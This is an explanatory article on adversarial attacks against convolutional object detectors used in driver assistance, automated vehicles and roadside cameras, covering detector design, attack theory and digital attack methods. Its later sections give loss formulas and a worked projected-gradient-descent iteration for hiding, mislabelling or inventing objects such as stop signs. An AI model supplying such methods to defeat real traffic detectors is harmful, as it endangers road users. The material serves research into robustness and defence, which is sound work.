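# Adversarial vulnerability of convolutional detectors in traffic and transport

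## How convolutional detectors find signs, vehicles and people, and what an adversarial input is

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that slides small learned filters over an image and combines their responses layer by layer. An object detector built on a CNN takes in a camera image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class label ("stop sign", "person", "car") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems, automated vehicles and roadside cameras use these detectors. A deliberately chosen change to the scene, such as a printed sticker on a sign, can make a detector miss an object, mislabel it or report one that is not there, while a person still reads the scene correctly. Researchers call this weakness adversarial vulnerability. Their attacks nearly always work on research models but have mostly failed on production cars.

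### From pixels to a labelled box

When a stop sign is in view of a car's forward camera, the detector receives the image as a grid of pixels, each described by three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the YOLO family of detectors, whose first version is simple enough to follow by hand. That version shrinks the image to 448 by 448 pixels, so the network starts from about 600,000 numbers.

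The first convolutional layer multiplies each small neighbourhood of pixels by a filter, a small grid of weights, and adds up the products. Suppose one filter is three by three, with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. Over the flat red face of the sign, the sum is zero. At a vertical edge where brightness jumps from 40 to 240, the sum is 600. So this filter responds mainly to vertical edges. Training sets the weights. The next layer applies its own filters to the first layer's responses, and after enough layers some responses depend on whole shapes, such as an octagon with lettering in it. The first YOLO has 24 convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, in which each unit takes input from the whole previous layer, so every box it predicts draws on the entire image. A pattern beside the sign can therefore affect the sign's score.

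The detector divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each 64 pixels wide. If the centre of the sign lies 300 pixels from the left and 140 from the top, it falls in the fifth column and third row, and that cell is responsible for detecting it. Each cell outputs two candidate boxes, making 98 for the whole image. A box consists of a position, a width, a height and a confidence. During training, the target for this confidence is the overlap between the predicted box and the true one if the cell holds an object, and zero otherwise. The standard measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

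The cell also outputs a probability for each class, on the assumption that some object is present. The score for "stop sign" is the product:

$$\text{score} = \Pr(\text{stop sign} \mid \text{object}) \times \Pr(\text{object}) \times \text{IoU}$$

Many later detectors output the middle term, or something close to it, under the name "objectness". (The first YOLO covered only 20 classes, none of them a stop sign. Later versions commonly train on COCO, a large public set of labelled photographs that does include them.)

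Most of the 98 boxes contain road or sky, and several may cover the same sign, so the detector filters them in two steps. It first discards every box whose score is below a confidence threshold. Then it removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, and repeats with the best box that remains. In *AdROD*, a study of stop-sign detection under attack, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) set the confidence threshold at 0.3 and the IoU limit at 0.4, which they describe as common values. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels sideways, have an IoU of 8,000 / 12,000, or 0.67, so the detector deletes the lower-scoring one. If the shift is 50 pixels, the IoU is 0.33 and the detector keeps both boxes, as it should if two signs hang side by side.

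YOLO is a one-stage detector, which locates and labels objects in a single pass. Two-stage detectors look for possible locations first. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) runs a small network over the grid of filter responses. At each of roughly 2,400 positions, the network scores nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes for objectness, meaning whether they contain an object of any known class rather than background. This produces more than 21,000 candidates, and a second stage classifies the most promising few hundred and adjusts their edges. With a large network, Faster R-CNN processed 5 frames per second, compared with 45 for YOLO, whose higher speed is useful in a moving car.

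*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a convolutional detector that can work without non-maximum suppression, because one of its output branches learns to give a single box per object. Most convolutional detectors still need this step, according to the paper. A detector without it still has a confidence threshold, which many attacks exploit.

### Which systems still use convolutional networks

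The rival architecture is the transformer, whose attention mechanism relates every part of the input directly to every other part, whereas a convolution combines neighbouring parts. The two are easily combined in one detector. DETR, the model that brought transformers into object detection, uses a convolutional network to extract features, which it then passes to a transformer, as *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey, sorts camera detectors for vehicles into convolutional, transformer and hybrid ones.

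Convolutional networks appear to be well established in driver assistance. Mobileye's *EyeQ* product page reports 200 million driver-assistance chips shipped and more than 50 carmakers as customers, and it describes the chip's deep-learning accelerator as the main source of computing power for convolutional networks. This is good evidence that the chips run such networks, but it does not identify the detector in any given car. The open-source system openpilot has switched to a mixed design. Its 2026 release, *openpilot 0.11*, pairs FastViT, a hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers, with a small transformer that does the driving. FastViT still predicts lane lines and the car ahead, but apart from a fallback for the car ahead, these outputs are only used for display. Erasing one would therefore not necessarily change what the car does.

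Automated driving has moved furthest from convolutional detectors. In December 2025 Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reported that Waymo, Tesla and Wayve were all moving towards transformer-based systems trained end to end, in which errors in the final driving decision are used to adjust every part of the network. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, keeps a component that outputs distinct objects. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, while a slower vision-language model handles unusual scenes. Waymo does not disclose there whether the encoder is convolutional. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Tesla, Wayve and Waabi were using networks that turn raw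 sensor data directly into steering commands, while Waymo maintained that purely end-to-end systems did not meet its safety standard. Autoware, an open-source package for automated driving, still finds traffic lights with YOLOX, a convolutional relative of YOLO.

NVIDIA offers both purely convolutional and transformer-based detectors for roadside cameras. The *TrafficCamNet Model Card* describes a purely convolutional detector of cars, people, road signs and two-wheelers. *TrafficCamNet Transformer*, released in November 2025 for traffic intersections, puts a transformer on top of a convolutional network. The company does not recommend the newer model for safety-critical uses, according to the safety notes for *TrafficCamNet Transformer Lite*.

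Experiments on convolutional detectors therefore apply most directly to driver assistance and roadside cameras. They are indirect evidence about the newest automated vehicles, because those vehicles may not use a purely convolutional detector and their makers publish too little for outsiders to check.

### Perturbations, patches and the three failures

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, though a person would still read it correctly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, classes such attacks as evasion. The attacker changes only the input to the trained model, not the training data or the model itself.

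One way to do this is a perturbation, a small change spread over the pixels of the image. To keep it small, researchers usually cap the change to any single number in the image at a limit written ε (epsilon):

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the altered one, and $i$ runs over every colour value of every pixel. A common limit is 8/255, which lets each value move by at most 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, or about 3 percent. A value of 120 can therefore become anything from 112 to 128. People rarely notice such small changes, but the detector's output can still change a great deal, because the attacker picks the direction of hundreds of thousands of changes so that their effects add up.

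A perturbation of this kind assumes that the attacker can edit the digital image, which someone standing at a junction with a roll of stickers cannot. An adversarial patch suits that person better. It is a visible pattern confined to one region, and inside the region it may change the pixels as much as it likes. Wu and colleagues write the result as

$$X_{adv} = M \odot A(P) + (1 - M) \odot X$$

where $X$ is the clean image, $P$ the patch, and $A$ the scaling, rotation and so on that fit the patch to the scene. The mask $M$ equals 1 where the patch lies and 0 everywhere else, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. In words: patch pixels inside the region, original pixels outside it. No ε appears. What limits a patch is its size and position, and what a printer can reproduce.

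Suppose that on the clean image the best box for the stop sign has a confidence of 0.92 and a class probability of 0.98 for "stop sign", which gives a score of 0.90. A patch lowers the confidence to 0.26 and the class probability to 0.96, so the score falls to 0.25. This is below the threshold of 0.3, and the box disappears. The attack worked almost entirely by lowering the confidence. If the score had fallen only to 0.35, the box would have stayed in the output. The sign would also stay detected if a second candidate box on it still scored 0.5, so the attacker has to push down every good candidate at once. This is why Vassilev and colleagues rate detectors as harder targets than classifiers, the simpler networks that give one label to a whole image.

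Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would make the detector report the sign again, but it would also make it report low-confidence boxes on billboards and shadows. Wu and colleagues consider this trade-off between missed objects and false alarms one of the main difficulties for any defence.

A hiding attack makes a detector miss a real object, as with the vanished stop sign. A mislabelling attack leaves the box in place but makes its class wrong. An appearing attack produces a box where there is no object. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) collects published cases of each: a printed pattern that kept an infrared detector from finding pedestrians, a mirror that reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign so that a classifier read it as 80, and posters on the road surface that made detectors report obstacles. A hidden stop sign may cause a car to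 drive through a junction without stopping, while a false obstacle may make it brake hard in front of following traffic.

### What the attacker knows, and how researchers count success

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its architecture and training data. White-box tests are meant to find the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues place grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. One way to carry out a black-box attack is transfer, in which the attacker builds the adversarial input against a model they can inspect, then tries it on the closed one. A demanding test of a defence is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence. Wu and colleagues,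 for example, let their stronger attacker know everything about their system except the random numbers it draws while running.

The standard measure of accuracy on ordinary images is mean average precision (mAP). Suppose a test set has 10 stop signs. At a strict confidence threshold, a detector finds 5 of them and makes no false reports, so its precision (the share of its reports that are right) is 100 percent and its recall (the share of real signs it finds) is 50 percent. At a loose threshold, it finds 9 but makes 3 false reports, so its precision is 75 percent and its recall is 90 percent. Average precision summarises this trade-off over all thresholds for one class, and mAP is the mean over classes. A report counts as right only if its box overlaps the true box by a required IoU. Benchmarks set different requirements, so their scores cannot be compared directly. Redmon and colleagues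 reported 63.4 percent for YOLO in 2015 on the PASCAL VOC benchmark, while Jocher and colleagues report 40.9 to 57.5 percent for the much better YOLO26 models on COCO, which averages over stricter overlaps. mAP is also a flawed measure of danger, because it gives a distant parked car the same weight as a pedestrian in the lane.

Researchers usually measure attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Interpreting this rate requires knowing what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success. Wu and colleagues treat each frame as an attempt, and count it as a success if the detector misses the sign, assigns it the wrong class or places its box badly. A study that counted only missed signs would report a lower rate for the same patch.

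The unit used to count an attack's successes matters even more. A camera that takes 30 frames per second records 150 frames during a five-second approach to a junction. An attack that succeeds in 90 percent of them still leaves 15 frames in which the detector finds the sign, which may be enough for a car whose software remembers a sign once detected. The same attack might have a success rate of zero if counted by approach. Researchers judge the detector's output frame by frame at the model level, and the behaviour of the whole vehicle at the system level. Much of the apparent disagreement in the literature comes from comparing model-level results with system-level results.

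| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Theory | Why can small changes move a network's output so far? |
| Experiments on digital images | How badly can a detector fail when the attacker controls every pixel? |
| Printed and projected patterns on research models | Does an attack survive distance, angle, light and a real camera? |
| Tests on production cars | Does it work on a system that people actually drive? |
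| Simulation of complete driving systems | Does a detection error lead to a missed stop or a collision? |
| Failures without an attacker | How often do detectors fail in ordinary use, and on what? |
| Studies in rail, aviation, shipping and roadside cameras | Do the findings hold outside the car? |
| Tests of defences | How much protection is left once the attacker knows the defence? |

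## Theory of why small changes move a convolutional network's output

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a trained network give a chosen wrong answer. They found one for every image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. AlexNet, a convolutional network that labels photographs, classified a set of altered photographs as ostriches. Another network, which recognised cars, failed to recognise them in altered images.

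Two of their measurements on handwritten digits have shaped later theory. In the first, with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 made the attacked network misread every digit. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits barely readable, yet the network still classified half of them correctly. In the second, the group trained two small networks on separate halves of the data, computed adversarial changes for one, and enlarged them to a typical size of 0.1. These changes made the other network misread 43 percent of the digits, compared with 2.7 percent for random noise of the same size. A theory therefore has to explain why the direction of a change matters so much more than its size, and why a direction that fools one network often fools another.

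Szegedy and colleagues' short-lived guess was that adversarial inputs are extremely rare but lie close to almost every ordinary image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* for a simpler cause, that networks behave too much like weighted sums. Suppose a detector takes in an image of 416 by 416 pixels with three colour values per pixel, giving 519,168 inputs, each scaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose also that it computes its confidence in one box by passing a weighted sum of these inputs through the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which converts any score $z$ to a value between 0 and 1. Some of the weights are 0.001 and the rest are −0.001.

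An attacker may change each input by at most 2/255, or about 0.008. They lower the input wherever the weight is positive and raise it wherever the weight is negative, so that every change pushes the score down. With $n$ inputs, an average weight size $m$ and a change of $\varepsilon$ per input, the total shift is

$$\varepsilon\, m\, n = \frac{2}{255} \times 0.001 \times 519{,}168 \approx 4.07$$

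A confidence of 0.90 corresponds to a score of about 2.20. Subtracting 4.07 lowers the score to −1.87 and the confidence to about 0.13, below a detection threshold of 0.3.

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, most of the changes cancel. What remains typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so the shift is about 0.006 and the confidence stays at 0.90. With 519,168 inputs, aligned changes are about 720 times as strong as random ones of the same size, since 720 is roughly the square root of that number. The weight of 0.001 is only illustrative, and networks with more inputs tend to have smaller weights, but the ratio does not depend on the weight. A detector can therefore pass any number of tests with random pixel noise and still be vulnerable to an attack.

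Real networks are only locally linear. Many use the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between passing its input on and outputting zero, the score before the sigmoid is exactly a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. A larger change to the image switches some units, which changes the weights. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily in an adversarial direction, the network's scores followed a series of nearly straight lines. Wrong answers persisted over a wide range, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples occur only in tiny, scattered pockets.

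The linear view also predicts that a crude attack should work. Their fast gradient sign method computes once how the training error changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that makes the error worse:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the training error for image $x$ with true label $y$. This single step made a convolutional network misclassify 87 percent of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A radial basis function network is much less linear and gives a confident answer only near examples it has stored. On handwritten digits, it still made mistakes in 55 percent of attacks, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 percent, compared with 97.6 percent for a standard network. Such models generalise poorly to new images, so they are not used to build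 detectors.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a version of the argument for convolutional networks with random weights. Their network answers yes or no according to the sign of its output, and the proof combines three bounds, each of which holds with high probability:

- The output is no larger than some constant $a$.
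- Its gradient, meaning how fast it changes in the steepest direction, is at least $C$.
- Within a distance of $2a/C$ from the image, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$, so it stays above $2C/3$.

Moving that distance along the gradient changes the output by at least $(2a/C) \times (2C/3) = 4a/3$, which exceeds $a$, so the sign flips. The distance needed does not grow with the number of inputs $n$, but the length of a typical image, treated as a list of numbers, grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so the required change shrinks relative to the image. The proof covers only untrained networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, but it shows that such convolutional networks can be fragile before they have learned anything.

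An adversarial patch breaks the assumption of tiny changes, but the same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of its effect. A patch of 42 by 42 pixels covers about 1 percent of the image and 5,292 inputs. If it moves each input by half the full range in the direction that lowers the confidence, the shift with the weights above is 5,292 × 0.001 × 0.5, or about 2.6, and the confidence drops from 0.90 to about 0.39. The linear approximation is least reliable for changes this large, so these figures are weak evidence, but they suggest why a patch can be about as effective as a perturbation that covers the whole image.

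### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

The linear argument does not explain why training produces such weights. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the cause to the data. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, though people cannot see them. Training a network only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using these patterns.

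To make this precise, they define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still agrees after the worst change $\delta$ that the attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

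Fragile features pass the first test and fail the second.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* describes an experiment in which every photograph in the CIFAR-10 training set was altered slightly until a standard network misclassified it, then relabelled to match the network's mistake. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". To a person, the whole set looked mislabelled. A new network was trained only on these images and tested on unaltered photographs. It classified 63.3 percent correctly when the false labels were random. In a harder version, every class received one fixed false label, so that everything visible in an image pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for normal training. The new network must have learned something from the invisible alterations that also helped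 it classify real photographs.

This also explains why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that attacks transferred most often to those that learned best from the mislabelled-looking set. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) proves, for a simple case, that ordinary training mainly learns the fragile features. The proof uses a two-layer convolutional network and artificial data in which the robust features are sparse and the fragile ones dense.

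The other half of the evidence has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues also built training images that kept only the features used by an already robust network, and reported that ordinary training on them produced robustness. Cleaning the data this way evidently does not remove the weakness, because when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* with perturbations of up to 8/255, the resulting network classified 2.0 percent of attacked images correctly. A network trained directly on adversarial inputs classified 61.6 percent correctly.

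In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether fragile features are useful across different ways of training. They trained networks on them by four methods, three of which use no labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. In the worst of the four, networks trained on fragile features from CIFAR-10 reached only 31 percent of the accuracy that the original images gave, compared with 79 percent for robust features. Fragile features therefore look more like shortcuts specific to training with labels than like general properties of the objects shown. This narrows the theory, but it still largely applies to traffic detectors because they normally learn from labelled boxes.

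Crawford and colleagues also separated attacks that exploit fragile features from attacks that exploit the quirks of one network. They checked whether an adversarial image also disturbed four other networks, trained in the same way from different random starting points. They then flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the images. Ordinary adversarial images kept their false label 95 percent of the time. Images built to exploit only one network's quirks returned to the correct label about 86 percent of the time. A camera on a moving car captures a sign at a new size and angle in every frame, so attacks that rely on such quirks would probably fail there, and those that survive are likely to be the ones that also work on other networks.

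### Geometry in hundreds of thousands of dimensions

Other arguments do not depend on how the network was trained. An image with $n$ colour values is a point in an $n$-dimensional cube. If a region fills less than half the cube's volume, almost every point in it lies very near its edge. If this is true of a classifier's "stop sign" region, a small change can move almost any image in that region out of it.

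Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, set out a theorem of this kind by Shafahi and colleagues. Let $s$ be the typical change per colour value and $U$ the highest density that images of the class reach anywhere in the cube, where 1 means that they are spread evenly. The probability that an image is either already misclassified or within reach of an adversarial change is then at least

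$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi n s^2}}{2\pi s\sqrt{n}}$$

With $s = 2/255$ and $U = 1$, this gives a probability of about 80 percent for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. For 519,168 values, the probability is within $10^{-45}$ of 1, whatever the classifier.

Photographs of stop signs do not fill the cube evenly, so $U$ can be enormous. If each colour value merely stayed within half of its range, the density $U$ would be at least $2^{519{,}168}$, a number with more than 156,000 digits, and the bound would guarantee nothing. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how real image classes behave as resolution rises. The classes became more tightly confined, which should in principle make a robust classifier possible, yet attacks got easier. High resolution therefore matters, but the theorem does not explain why, and the researchers leave open whether the cause lies in the data or in the design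 of the networks.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, collected inputs that a network confidently assigned to one class and estimated in how many independent directions they varied. For a standard convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, whereas real photographs of one class vary in roughly 10 to 20. Nearly all the inputs the network classifies as cats look like static to a person, and because they spread through almost the whole space, every photograph of a truck is close to one. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had class regions of lower dimension, down to about 250 for the most robust. The class regions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, had about as high a dimension as those of the ordinary classifiers, even when its image network was a transformer,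 so convolution is not the cause.

It is less clear what causes the correlation. The researchers found their confident inputs by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network classified it with high confidence. If a short adjustment is enough, the resulting inputs are still mostly noise, so they vary in nearly every direction. High dimension and closeness may therefore both measure the same fragility.

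### Features that share neurons

Since 2025 several groups have looked for the mechanism inside the network. A layer with a few hundred neurons may need to represent thousands of features. It can do so by superposition, which means giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron activities and letting the directions overlap. If feature $i$ is active with strength $a_i$ along direction $v_i$, a later layer that reads out feature $j$ gets

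$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

Interference is the total that unrelated features add to the reading of a given feature because they overlap with it. It stays small on ordinary images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many. A hundred unrelated features, each with strength 0.1 and an overlap of 0.1, add 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading, as much as the real feature adds at full strength. This is the same as the linear argument, with features in place of pixels.

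Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on small artificial networks where they could set the amount of overlap. In a network with as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial input. Attacks succeeded when the network had to represent 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and the directions found by a standard attack had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the predicted ones, where 1 means identical. Transfer of attacks between networks rose from 5 to 98 percent as correlations in the training data forced the networks' features into the same arrangement.

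Results for image classifiers were more mixed. Using transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the group compared the effects of attacks on the various classes with the effects predicted from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 when the model represented the ten classes in only two dimensions, but 0.16 when it used ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so they must also have exploited something other than overlap. A traffic detector with a few dozen classes and hundreds of values feeding its output layer looks more like the ten-dimensional case. However, strong regularisation, a training penalty on large weights, can compress the representation even in a layer with ample dimensions, and in the group's experiments it raised the correlation back to 0.79.

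Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause. They found that a tool for decomposing neuron activity into separate features worked better on robust versions of ResNet18, a convolutional network, as one would expect if features overlapped less in those versions. But nobody can yet vary superposition in a full-sized network and measure the effect on its robustness. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, likewise points out that Stevinson and colleagues' evidence from deep networks is correlational and covers only the final layer. Superposition is enough to cause vulnerability in a toy network, but how much it contributes in a detector is unknown.

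### Must a robust network be less accurate?

If fragile features help a network classify ordinary images, a network that stops using them should be less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues drew on a model by Tsipras and colleagues in which this happens. In a simplified version, one robust feature gives the right class 95 percent of the time, and each of 10,000 independent weak features favours the right class by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weak features favours the right class by 500 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that adds them up is almost always right. An attacker who can shift each weak feature by 0.1 changes its average from +0.05 to −0.05, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the robust feature is right 95 percent of the time with or without the attack. On this data, no classifier can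 be both nearly perfect and robust to the attack.

The conflict disappears if the sturdy feature is always right, because a classifier can then be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ilyas and colleagues describe a comparable case in which ordinary training still produces an accurate but fragile solution, and only training against an attacker produces the robust one. The dispute is therefore about whether real images contain enough sturdy information to classify them. Images of road signs plausibly do, since signs are designed for legibility and people read them reliably. This is much less plausible for an image of a pedestrian twenty pixels tall at dusk.

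The experiments fit both positions. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mix of clean and adversarial digits, its error on clean digits fell from 0.94 to 0.84 percent. Such training usually lowers accuracy on clean photographs. Gorton and Lewis attribute this to lost capacity, because a network can hold fewer features when they overlap less. If they are right, a larger network could recover some of the lost accuracy. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness exists for current training methods, but no one has shown that it is unavoidable.

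### What convolution adds

Most of the theory so far applies to any trained network. Three properties of convolutional networks affect how this vulnerability appears in a detector.

One cause is aliasing, which arises when a network shrinks its grid of responses by skipping positions. Take a row of grey pixels with value 120 and change them alternately to 116 and 124. The stripes are nearly invisible and their average is still 120. A layer that samples only every second pixel receives either all 116s or all 124s, depending on where it starts. The layer therefore turns a fine pattern into a broad change in brightness, and moving the image by one pixel reverses that change. Averaging neighbouring pixels before skipping removes this pattern, but an attacker can switch to coarser ones.

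Szegedy and colleagues accounted for aliasing when they calculated how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change. The first layer moves its filters four pixels at a time, so 16 different fine patterns can merge into one. Its upper limit was 2.75 times, and the limits for later convolutional layers were 7 to 11 times. Multiplied over all eight layers with weights, ignoring the normalisation steps between them, the limits allow a magnification of almost 800,000 times. Real changes may never approach these limits, so a large limit does not prove that the network is vulnerable, although a small one would guarantee safety. Aliasing is not unique to convolution, since vision transformers also reduce resolution when they cut an image into tiles.

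Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2019 that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tend to classify objects by texture, whereas people go by shape. Given a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, the networks tend to classify it as an elephant. Small filters detect local texture easily, but detecting an outline requires combining features over many layers. Training data also matters, because Geirhos and colleagues made networks rely more on shape by changing the training images. Texture is convenient for an attacker to alter because a sticker can change the surface of a stop sign while leaving its octagonal outline intact, so a person still recognises it.

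Patches depend on the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a given output. Each 3 by 3 filter reaches one grid step further in every direction. Suppose a detector halves its grid five times, using one such filter layer each time. An output then depends on a square 63 pixels wide, and one grid step now spans 32 pixels of the original image. Every further 3 by 3 layer widens the square by 64 pixels. Six more make it 447 pixels wide, larger than the whole 416-pixel image. A patch on a lamp post can therefore change the score of a box around a pedestrian some distance away. Its influence usually fades with distance, because fewer paths through the network lead from the edge of the field to the output. A transformer has no such built-in limit. Convolution restrains distant patches somewhat, although in a deep detector the restraint is weak. (*Experiments on digital images*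 compares the two designs by measurement.)

### Why theory gives no failure rate for a road

All of these results concern classifiers, which are easier to attack than detectors. More importantly, the theorems establish that a harmful change exists near an image, but not how often a car will encounter one. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged at the outset that they had no deep understanding of how often such inputs occur.

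A failure rate per kilometre depends on how many people put up adversarial patterns and where, how much of each pattern survives distance, lighting and the lens, and what the car does after a missed detection. The equations include none of these quantities. The factor of 720 applies to noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, so it is not evidence that detectors are reliable in ordinary driving, where rain, glare and dirt change whole regions together. Even if every view of every stop sign were proven to have a perturbation within 2/255 that hides the sign, a fleet might still drive for years without missing one, or a car might miss one at the first junction where somebody has put up an effective sticker.

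## Experiments on digital images

In digital experiments, researchers directly change the pixel values of stored photographs and run the detector on the result. Nobody on a street could control an image so completely, so these experiments measure how badly a detector can fail rather than how often it will.

### Computing a perturbation against a detector

An attack reuses the tools of training. In training, a loss function measures how wrong the detector's output is, and the training program changes the network's weights to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the pixels. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, write a detector's loss as the sum of three terms:

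$$L = L_{\text{obj}} + L_{\text{box}} + L_{\text{class}}$$

The terms penalise errors about whether a box holds an object, where the object is and what it is. Their exact form varies between detectors. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, give typical versions for a single candidate box:

$$L_{\text{obj}} = -p \log \hat p - (1-p)\log(1-\hat p)$$

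$$L_{\text{box}} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} (b_k - \hat b_k)^2$$

$$L_{\text{class}} = -\sum_i s_i \log \hat s_i$$

Symbols with a hat are the detector's predictions, and those without are the correct values. The objectness $p$ is 1 if the box holds an object and 0 otherwise. The four values $b_k$ are the box's two position coordinates, its height and its width, and $s_i$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for every other. For a box on a stop sign, a predicted objectness of 0.92 and a class probability of 0.98 are close to the correct values of 1, so the objectness loss is only −log 0.92, or 0.08, and the class loss is only 0.02.

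For a hiding attack, the attacker pretends that the correct answer is an empty list, written ∅. The target objectness of every box is then 0, and the loss for the box on the sign jumps to −log 0.08, or 2.53. Lowering this loss makes the sign disappear. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step of the full size $\varepsilon$:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_{\text{obj}}(x, \varnothing)\big)$$

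The repeated form, projected gradient descent, takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a new gradient before each one:

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big[x'_t - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'_t} L_{\text{obj}}(x'_t, \varnothing)\big)\Big]$$

The projection $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ returns any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original photograph to the nearest permitted value.

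Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 8/255 and $\alpha$ is 2/255. One red value in the photograph is 120, so it may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attack started from a random point in that range, 121, and three steps have raised the value to 127. The detector now gives the sign's box an objectness of 0.80. The fourth iteration runs as follows:

1. The detector processes the altered image. The target objectness is 0, so the loss for this box is −log(1 − 0.80), or 1.61.
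2. Backpropagation, which training uses to adjust weights, calculates how the loss would change if each colour value rose slightly. For this red value the result is −0.003, so raising it would lower the loss.
3. The attack discards the 0.003 and keeps only the minus sign. It moves the value a full step in the helpful direction, from 127 to 129.
4. The projection moves 129 back to 128, the highest permitted value.

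Every other colour value in the image moves at the same time, by a full step however small its gradient.

Small changes to the target produce the other attacks. Chow and colleagues turn the hiding attack into an appearing attack by replacing the minus sign in front of $\alpha$ with a plus, which raises the loss for the empty list until the detector reports boxes where there are no objects. For a mislabelling attack, they keep the correct boxes, replace the label (in one example, every stop sign becomes an umbrella) and lower the full loss. An untargeted attack raises the full loss for the correct answer without aiming for a particular error. Nguyen and colleagues also describe attacks that slow the detector by creating so many false boxes that non-maximum suppression takes too long to sort through them.

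Repeating the attack step lowers detection accuracy much further. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, attacked DETR on the COCO photographs, where it normally scores 42.0 mAP. A single step of about 13/255 reduced the score to 29.3, while ten steps within a tighter limit of 10/255 reduced it to 9.5.

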